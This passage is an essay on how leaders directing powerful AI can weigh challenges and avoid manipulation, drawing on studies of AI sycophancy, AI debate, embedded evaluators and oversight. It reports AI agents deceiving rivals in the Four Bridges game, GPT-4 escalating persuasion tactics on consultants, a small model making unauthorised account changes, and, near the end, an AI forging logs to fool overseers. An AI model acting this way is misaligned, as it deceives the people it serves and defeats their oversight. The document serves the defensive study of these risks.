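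Sperber and colleagues cite experiments in which children from about the age of four took a puppet's dishonesty into account. Michaelian objects that the researchers had told the children about the puppet beforehand, and that people rarely have such information about a speaker. Leaders often have it, or could get it, because an adviser's earlier claims are on file. The experiments therefore support checking an adviser's record, even if they don't show that anyone can spot a liar by watching him.

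His argument also covers only honesty, and he leaves open how well people judge competence. He thinks slow, deliberate checks can be highly reliable but take too much effort to use often. A chief executive can ask her staff to do them for the few decisions that matter most.

Sperber and colleagues think speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which leaves fewer occasions when lying benefits the speaker. Michaelian thinks honesty would be common even without that vigilance. If Sperber and colleagues are right, a leader who stopped checking what people said would gradually hear more lies.

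### When the speaker is a fluent machine

Most of this evidence concerns people talking to people. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that AI removes much of the information vigilance relies on. People take fluent, confident prose as a sign of competence, and AI systems write that way whether or not they are right. Kubsch cites a check of research proposals that a leading model drafted without access to the literature, which found that 44.5% of the references were invented. He also cites doctors who judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe.

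Benevolence is just as hard to judge. An AI adviser earns no commission, but the company behind it may, and the chatbot in Smith and colleagues' experiment had a harmful aim that its users couldn't see. A good record is also weaker evidence when a company can change a system overnight, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

The listener then has to rely more on checking the content, and how well they can do that depends on what they know. Kubsch thinks a reader needs only enough knowledge for a claim to fit or contradict, not the answer itself. He also counts asking a teacher or following up a reference as checking, so a chief executive who can't read code can still ask someone who can. But in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues studied, the AI typically made more factual claims in an exchange than she or her staff could follow up before replying.

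### Calibrated vigilance

Kubsch's remedy is calibrated vigilance, or examining a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. He describes it in terms of discrimination and threshold, as in signal detection theory. He judges calibration by how a person uses the evidence she has, so she can be well calibrated in trusting a false claim if nothing she knows gives her reason to doubt it, but not in trusting a claim because it sounds confident, even if it turns out to be true.

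By this standard, people should be open to a challenge in proportion to how strongly the reasons and the source's record suggest it is true. We can call this calibrated openness. Alexander's rule of ignoring convincing arguments is a special case of it, for subjects in which feeling convinced is no evidence of what is true.

Calibrated vigilance resembles appropriate reliance, which in research on automated systems such as autopilots means trusting a system as much as its reliability warrants. People over-rely when they trust it more than that and under-rely when they trust it less. Kubsch's version applies to each claim instead of to the system as a whole. It also covers what a person adds to her knowledge, which matters for a leader because a false belief about her tests could affect every later release, not just one decision.

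The leader also needs to know how reliable the system is overall. Suppose her own checks lead her to keep 95% of an AI adviser's true claims and 50% of its false ones. If 70 of its 100 claims are true, she makes 30 errors by believing them all and about 19 by checking them. If 95 are true, she makes 5 errors by believing them all and about 7 by checking them, because she rejects more true claims than false ones. Kubsch says that no reader can see a system's true reliability, but a leader could estimate it by comparing its past advice with what happened.

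Researchers on automation mostly try to improve reliance by redesigning the system, for instance by having it display explanations or its confidence. Kubsch notes that such features can also make people accept more wrong answers, and that their protection ends when someone switches to another system. He would rather help people develop a habit of checking. But his paper is theoretical, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet tested vigilance as a measured habit, especially when the AI is confidently wrong.

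### AI agents under pressure from users

Leaders may use AI agents as advisers or to screen incoming messages, so it matters how well the agents judge a challenge. Basta and colleagues tested this with seven models, using about 23,000 conversations. The results don't show how a human leader would respond.

The researchers chose questions in subjects such as law, health and mathematics that a model answered the same way four times in a row, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. A simulated user then pressed for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook without reporting its contents. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented otherwise.

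| Model | Gave way to a wrong user: disagreement → citation | Gave way to a right user: disagreement → citation | d′: disagreement → citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% → 14% | 40% → 70% | 1.6 → 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% → 14% | 46% → 67% | 1.6 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% → 97% | 79% → 93% | 0.7 → −0.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% → 78% | 83% → 86% | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% → 81% | 84% → 91% | 0.9 → 0.4 |
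| Ministral 3 3B | 74% → 74% | 90% → 86% | 0.6 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% → 96% | 99% → 98% | too close to 100% to estimate |

The disagreement figures include conversations in which the user also stated an occupation. Basta and colleagues left those out of their main comparison and found smaller changes, but citations still made five models more inclined to give way: both GPT-6 models, DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. Citations also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right users from wrong ones, even though only right users cited real books and a model might have recognised a standard textbook.

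Stronger wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give way. Repeating the demand up to five times had more effect. It lowered GPT-6 Luna Pro's threshold for changing its answer (c) from 1.08 under plain disagreement to −0.07, while the model's ability to judge which users were right (d′) stayed between 1.6 and 1.7.

The researchers also tested a written instruction on three models. It told the model to recheck its answer when a user insisted or claimed status, and to change the answer only for an argument or fact that held up. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often GPT-6 Luna gave way from 7% to 1% if the user was wrong, but also from 61% to 32% if the user was right. At these rates, if 20 of 100 challenges were warranted, its errors would rise slightly, from about 13 to about 14. If a missed correction counted ten times as much as an unwarranted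 concession, the weighted total would rise from about 84 to about 137.

The instruction hardly changed Ministral 3B. It improved discrimination only for Llama, which had been deferring to almost everyone. Even a plain warning not to simply agree with the user made GPT-6 Luna less likely to accept right answers as well as wrong ones.

This is only a partial test of the instruction, because the simulated users never gave an argument. The models asked for clarification in 17% of conversations but never got a reply. A real engineer who was right could have answered, and the instruction might then have done less harm to good challenges.

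A second experiment did give the models something to check. The same models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if the system confirmed the customer's identity. Five of them, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98% of confirmed customers. Llama had given way readily earlier, but it didn't here, where it had a clear rule and a fact to check.

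The smaller models did worse. Ministral 3B sometimes made unauthorised changes, mostly for users who claimed authority, and Ministral 8B refused half of the confirmed customers. All the conversations followed one simple scenario, and leaders making decisions rarely get a reliable notice that the other person is right.

### Weighing a speaker's motives

A screening agent would also need to allow for what a speaker stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared AI models with a formula from cognitive science. The formula assumes that a speaker cares about

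λ × the listener's outcome + (1 − λ) × the speaker's own outcome

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for an altruistic one. The listener works backwards from the recommendation to what the speaker probably knows.

Suppose a consultant recommends a system that will either gain the leader 1 or cost her 1, and he earns a commission worth 1 if she buys it. Let λ be the weight he gives her payoff relative to his own. If λ is 0.8, and we allow for moderate error in his choices, he would recommend a good system 88% of the time and a bad one 23% of the time. His recommendation should raise her estimate that the system is good from 50% to 79%. If λ is 0.2, he would recommend a bad system 77% of the time, and her estimate should rise only to 53%. She can therefore learn something from an adviser who earns a commission, provided he also cares what happens to her.

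In short invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the judgements of four leading models matched the formula with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse. When Wu and colleagues then used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, the correlations fell below 0.2. Asking the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations to 0.31 at most. The models did better on short messages than on long ones.

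The correlations measure whether a model's view of a product was consistent with its view of the speaker, not whether either view was correct. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The failure would still matter to a leader who used such a system to screen her mail, since a lobbyist's memo resembles a sponsorship message more than a tidy scenario.

### Honest warnings that listeners doubted

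In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four AI agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it, and one is a "death room" where an agent loses a point. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does. Across 392 games with eight leading models, the informed agent acted deceptively in 73%, usually by proposing the death room to another agent or keeping quiet about it.

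In the honest games, 237 agents received a warning. Of those that voiced scepticism, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others. This association may not be causal. Vague warnings, for example, may have been both easier to doubt and harder to act on. Because the comparison covers only honest warnings, it also can't show how often scepticism saved an agent from a trick.

The doubters had some excuse, because they had no reason to think that another player could know which room was deadly. In another version, the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew, but not which one. The share of honest games in which anyone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%, or 1 game in 229. The agents needed evidence that a speaker might be competent. Being more trusting in general would have left them open to the agents that proposed the death room.

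The same announcement sharply reduced deception by the informed agents in six of the eight models, and in GPT-5.6 Sol deception fell from 90% of games to none. Casey and colleagues suspect this happened because the other agents began asking who knew. That fits the view that listeners' vigilance helps keep speakers honest, at least among these agents. But the number of games with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, mostly because the informed agent denied knowing anything when asked, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of those games.

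## Practices for people who direct powerful AI

The agents in that game made better use of honest warnings once they knew that one of them had real information. A leader is seldom told this, but she can arrange in advance to receive challenges in a form she can judge. Researchers have tested some methods of doing so, mostly on people who were not leaders, while support for the other methods rests on inference.

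### Writing down what would change her mind

The chief executive who insists on outside testing could write a note while nobody is pressing her and give a copy to a director. She could write, for example, that she will shorten the tests if most of the outside team's test items match earlier ones, and lengthen them if that team finds a serious fault that her own staff missed. Someone who wants the tests cut then has to produce the matching items, and if he does, she will find it harder to dismiss them.

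No list covers everything, so she also has to decide what to do with challenges that meet none of her conditions. Suppose she hears 100 challenges, 20 of them warranted, and that half of the warranted ones and 5% of the unwarranted ones meet a listed condition. If she accepts only those, she misses 10 corrections and makes 4 unwarranted concessions. If she also judges the rest as she did before, accepting 80% of the warranted ones and 40% of the unwarranted ones, she misses 2 corrections and makes about 34 unwarranted concessions. Accepting only challenges that meet a listed condition suits a decision such as publishing a model's weights, and judging the rest as well suits a decision such as halting a training run.

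The best evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) compares large American heart trials from before and after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, and 2 of 25 did afterwards. Other things changed in the same years, and the comparison can't show how many real benefits the later trials missed. Nobody seems to have tested whether written conditions work for leaders. Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds suggests that someone other than the leader's own staff should judge whether a condition has been met.

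### Checking the grounds away from the persuader

People who doubt an AI's answer often ask it to justify itself. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study called "GenAI as a Power Persuader", which followed 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants through 4,339 prompts as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, the model produced more statistics in favour of it. When they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. It then mixed claims of credibility, reasoned argument and friendly appeals, and the conversation began to resemble a sales pitch. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, probably because the 72 were only those who tried to check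 the model's work.

GPT-4 is an old model, and the researchers recorded its behavior but did not compare consultants who checked it in different ways. Newer models often give way instead. Most of the models Basta and colleagues tested became more likely to do so when a simulated user cited a source or repeated a demand, even if the user was wrong. So a leader learns little by arguing with a chatbot, because it may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

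She learns more by asking for the log, the test files or the original document, and having someone who doesn't answer to the persuader open it. For a long memo, she can check a sample. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study typically made about 37 factual claims per conversation. If 30% are false, a random five will include at least one false claim 83% of the time, and if 16% are false, 58% of the time. She has to pick the five herself. A false claim doesn't prove the conclusion wrong, but it helps her judge how far to rely on the claims she hasn't checked.

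Outside checks also help a leader accept unwelcome arguments. If she thinks an adviser is as likely to be a manipulator as to be honest, he can never raise her estimate that her policy is wrong from 10% to much above 15%, however many convincing arguments he makes. But he could ask for an independent team to rerun a test, which would confirm a real fault 90% of the time and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. A confirmed fault would raise her estimate from 10% to 67%, whatever she thinks of him. Outside checks should make her less likely both to be manipulated and to reject sound arguments, although this is an inference from the arithmetic and from experiments on strangers and AI agents.

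The consultants' study also recommends training staff to recognise persuasive tactics, which has the drawbacks of inoculation, and using "judge agents", AI systems that criticise other AI systems' output. Judge agents need checking too. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), he wrote that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

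### Hearing the best case for both sides

A memo can mislead even when every claim in it is accurate, so a leader also needs someone to supply what the writer left out. A person who wants the opposite decision is the most likely to do that.

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed that presidents hear competing advocates instead of a single recommendation their staff had already agreed on. The advocates needed comparable skill, information and influence, the president had to help supervise the process, and there had to be time for real argument. A neutral custodian would keep the debate fair. George worked from historical cases, which can't show how often the method would have changed a decision for the better. The need for evenly matched advocates matters more now that AI can help prepare their arguments. If the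 head of sales has a leading AI model draft his case and the safety engineer writes hers without help, the leader is not hearing two equal advocates.

Organisations often assign someone to disagree. James Thomson, a former American official, wrote in 1968 that the Johnson administration had treated George Ball this way, although Ball sincerely opposed escalating the Vietnam War. Colleagues regarded him as the in-house devil's advocate and invited him to speak from time to time. This let everyone feel that they had given the case against the war a fair hearing while the escalation continued.

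Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent in experiments published in 2001. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with a devil's advocate, and people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held. These experiments counted ideas, so they don't show whether people were persuaded by the right arguments. Assigned critics can still help. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

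An AI debater argues an assigned side and has no stake in the matter, and experiments with AI debaters measure accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans and others online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, then questioned either one AI adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time, or two that argued opposite sides. The advisers cited sources in both setups.

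A single adviser who disagreed with people changed the minds of 75% of those who had been wrong and 51% of those who had been right, a d′ of only about 0.65. Accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with two advisers but slipped from 61% to 60% with one.

Among judges with mainstream views, 36% of those who started out right ended up wrong after hearing one adviser, compared with 13% after hearing two advisers debate. Judges who started out wrong ended up right about equally often, 42% of the time with one adviser and 43% with two. On average, then, debate helped by protecting people from bad arguments, and it didn't make them less open to good ones. But very confident judges who started out wrong changed their minds less often after a debate (33%) than after hearing one adviser (42%). That difference could be chance, but it deserves a larger test because most leaders are confident judges.

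Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51% to 49% among those who questioned a single AI adviser. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its gain may reflect a starting score that was low by chance. The groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could also be chance with 80 to 90 people in each group.

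Debate helped AI judges much less. It helped GPT-5.2, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was close to statistically significant. A leader who asks an older or weaker AI system to read both cases and report the winner may therefore lose the benefit of hearing them.

### Reviewers who decide separately

For important challenges, a leader can ask several people to review the evidence. Suppose each of three independent reviewers accepts 80% of warranted changes and 40% of unwarranted ones. A majority then accepts about 90% of warranted changes, since all three reviewers accept 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two accept 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). The same calculation gives 35% for unwarranted changes. The figures in the table are for 100 challenges, of which 20 are warranted.

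| Who must agree | Warranted accepted | Unwarranted accepted | d′ | c | Cost if both errors cost 1 | Cost if a missed correction costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 | 36 | 72 |
| Any one of three | 99% | 78% | 1.6 | −1.6 | 63 | 64 |
| Majority of three | 90% | 35% | 1.6 | −0.4 | 30 | 49 |
| All three | 51% | 6% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 15 | 103 |

Asking three people instead of one makes it easier to tell warranted changes of mind from unwarranted ones. The improvement is about the same under every voting rule, because it comes from having three separate readings of the evidence. The rule only sets how strong the case for a change must be. Majority rule accepts more warranted changes and fewer unwarranted ones than a single reviewer does. Unanimity accepts hardly any unwarranted changes, but it rejects half of the warranted ones. It does less harm than majority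 rule only if rejecting a warranted change is less than three times as bad as accepting an unwarranted one.

All of this depends on the reviewers making independent errors. If all three read the same persuader's memo and react to it in the same way, they cast the same vote. Every rule then accepts 80% of his proposals when he is right and 40% when he is wrong, as a single reviewer would. If he also wins them over 80% of the time when he is wrong, d′ falls to zero, even though each proposal they accept has three signatures.

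A persuader may need to reach only one reviewer. If he secures one vote in favour, 64% of unwarranted changes pass under majority rule and 16% under unanimity. If he secures one vote against, 64% of warranted changes still pass under majority rule, but none pass under unanimity. The leader should therefore choose the rule according to whether a persuader is more likely to promote changes or block them.

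Carro and colleagues' results with human judges support independent voting. When they combined the judges' separate verdicts by majority, group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among AI judges, discussion that had to end in agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In three-member panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer 26% of the time, and a lone judge with the wrong answer switched 18% of the time. With different models on the panel, those rates were 19% and 26%. Reviewers should write down their verdicts before they talk, and AI panels should use different models.

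### Setting the burden of proof

A leader can turn the rule for the best threshold into a probability. She should accept a change once the chance that it is warranted exceeds

cost of an unwarranted concession ÷ (cost of an unwarranted concession + cost of a missed correction)

If wrongly publishing a model's weights would be 50 times as bad as wrongly keeping them private, a leader should be 98% sure before publishing them. If running a training job with a hidden fault is 20 times as bad as pausing a sound one, a 5% chance of a fault is enough to pause.

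The same 5% threshold applies when someone asks her to restart. She should resume once the chance of a fault drops below it, and a good rerun of the safety test might be enough. Leaders who pause quickly but demand certainty before resuming, or the reverse, are favoring whichever state they happen to be in. Refusing to restart can also cause irreversible harm, for example if customers stay on an older model with a security flaw while she waits and someone steals their data.

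A leader should judge a small step by what it makes possible. A persuader who can't get her to publish a model's weights might ask her to share them with one partner, then with ten, and each request will look modest next to the last.

This practice shifts a leader's errors toward the less harmful kind, but it doesn't help her judge arguments. It needs little evidence beyond the arithmetic if her estimates of the harms are roughly right. Meyer and Kuchar's review found that people tend to adjust too little when stakes change. Writing the percentage down beforehand may help, though nobody appears to have tried it with leaders.

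### Keeping score of reversals and refusals

Jones and colleagues' participants learned which AI assistant to trust only when someone told them the right answers. To get similar feedback, a leader should log the challenges she accepts and refuses, with her reasons and how sure she was. Six months later, someone who took no part in the decisions should review a random sample. Suppose she refused 52 challenges in a year and 4 of them were warranted. A random sample of 10 refusals would have a 59% chance of including at least one of those 4. Without the review, she might never hear of them again.

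A leader often can't tell whether she responded correctly to a real challenge, so she can add planted ones. Airport X-ray software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then tells screeners whether they caught them. Her staff could plant bad challenges, such as a polished memo built on an invented test result, and good ones, such as a blunt note about a real fault that engineers deliberately left in a practice report.

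Deliberately including sound objections among the challenges a leader hears might also keep her looking for them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Leaders may likewise stop noticing sound objections if they rarely hear one, though judging arguments is very different from searching images.

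Researchers would need to plant about 80 warranted challenges before a course on resisting persuasion, and another 80 after it, to show reliably that a team's acceptance of such challenges had fallen from 80% to 60%. Ten executives could each take eight before the course and eight after.

Planted challenges have a serious side effect, because a leader who suspects that an alarming memo is a test may not act on it. On the morning of 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers reported a hijacking to the American air-defence centre, the officer who answered asked whether it was real or an exercise. A leader should treat every challenge as real until she has checked it, and staff who plant one should tell her the same day that it was a test.

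### Outside evaluators and the board

A leader's own staff may keep quiet to protect their careers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Such evaluators could be valuable to a leader because their pay and promotion don't depend on her release date.

Anthropic gives the nonprofit METR fairly strong terms as an outside evaluator. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to. Other evaluators get weaker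 terms. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

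Altman had promised "employee-like access". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) point out that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

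Restrictions on conversation matter most for correcting a leader, because an engineer who has given up on telling her may still tell an outsider. He will be less willing to do so if he thinks he could lose his job. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the firings give other employees a reason not to talk to outsiders.

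Evaluators also have reasons to withhold criticism. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims. If an evaluator leaves out some findings, a clean report is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, just as silence from reluctant advisers is. Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine helps readers judge how much to rely on its reports, and any company that embeds evaluators should grant them the same right.

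Money can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic pays for the work of its first named evaluator, Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and discovered new vulnerabilities. These exercises are good evidence that outsiders can notice what insiders miss, but they don't show how often executives changed course as a result. OpenAI's four outside evaluators cover different subjects, so on most questions the leader has a single outside opinion. None of them checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI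 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

The White House accord of 29 September, which Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed, goes further on paper in one respect. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems. The committee can therefore hear from outsiders without going through the chief executive, whom a board can usually overrule.

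The accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method, and each company designates its own committee. If the directors get their technical understanding from the chief executive, anyone who persuades her has in effect persuaded them too. The committee would be a better check on her if she had no say in what evaluators tell it and if it examined a sample of the warnings she rejected. These changes would add little risk of unwarranted concessions, because evaluators advise and don't decide. But evaluators' tests can mislead, so their alarms need checking like anyone else's. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, says it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the settings tested.

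### If the persuader can forge the evidence

An AI system much more capable than its users might make false reasons look checkable by altering a log, choosing the one test that fails or finding a weakness in a reviewer's judgement. Carro and colleagues cite work in which models trained through debate learned to exploit the judge, and theoretical arguments that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win.

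Possible tampering weakens the evidence from the independent rerun. When the leader was sure that nobody had tampered with the rerun, a confirmed fault raised her estimate from 10% to 67%. If there is a 10% chance that the persuader can dictate the result, the same report raises her estimate only to 41%. If the chance is 50%, her estimate rises to 17%, little more than it would after an unsupported argument from a doubtful adviser.

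A leader can gain a lot by making checks hard to forge, even if she doesn't become a better judge of arguments. People she chose should run the checks on machines the AI system can't write to, using records copied before the dispute began. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems may cover up misbehaviour.

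If a persuader controls the records, the machines and the reviewers' information, no practice for weighing reasons will work. A leader in that position is better off relying on fixed limits on irreversible actions and pausing the system in question, although someone could exploit her readiness to pause by fabricating evidence of faults in a rival's system. A leader who doesn't yet face such a persuader would miss many good corrections if she acted as though she did.

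### Questions without an answer key

Some challenges concern values, such as how much risk to the public would justify a month's lead over a competitor. Nobody can mark a planted challenge on that question right or wrong, so d′ has no meaning. The debate experiments don't help much either, because the researchers chose claims with known answers.

Many of these disputes are partly factual, so the leader can start by separating the factual questions from the rest. She will eventually find out whether a rival releases a similar model within a month, but that won't tell her what she should have risked to release first. A persuader may try to settle the question of risk by exaggerating the rival's progress.

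In the remaining cases, she can still test whether irrelevant things are influencing her. Her staff could give ten executives the same argument for delay, attributing it to the head of sales for half of them and to the head of safety for the other half. On a factual claim, the speakers' records are a good reason to believe one more than the other. On a question of how much risk is acceptable, a large gap between the two groups' responses suggests that loyalty is shaping their judgment, as it did in the news studies. She can also ask whether she would accept the same reasoning if it led to the opposite decision, and whether she still agrees with it a week later.

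A leader can pass these tests of consistency and still be wrong. A persuader who changed her values gradually might never cause her to fail one. She should therefore be slower to act alone on a new view of what matters than on a new fact, especially where other people would bear the risk and she could ask them.
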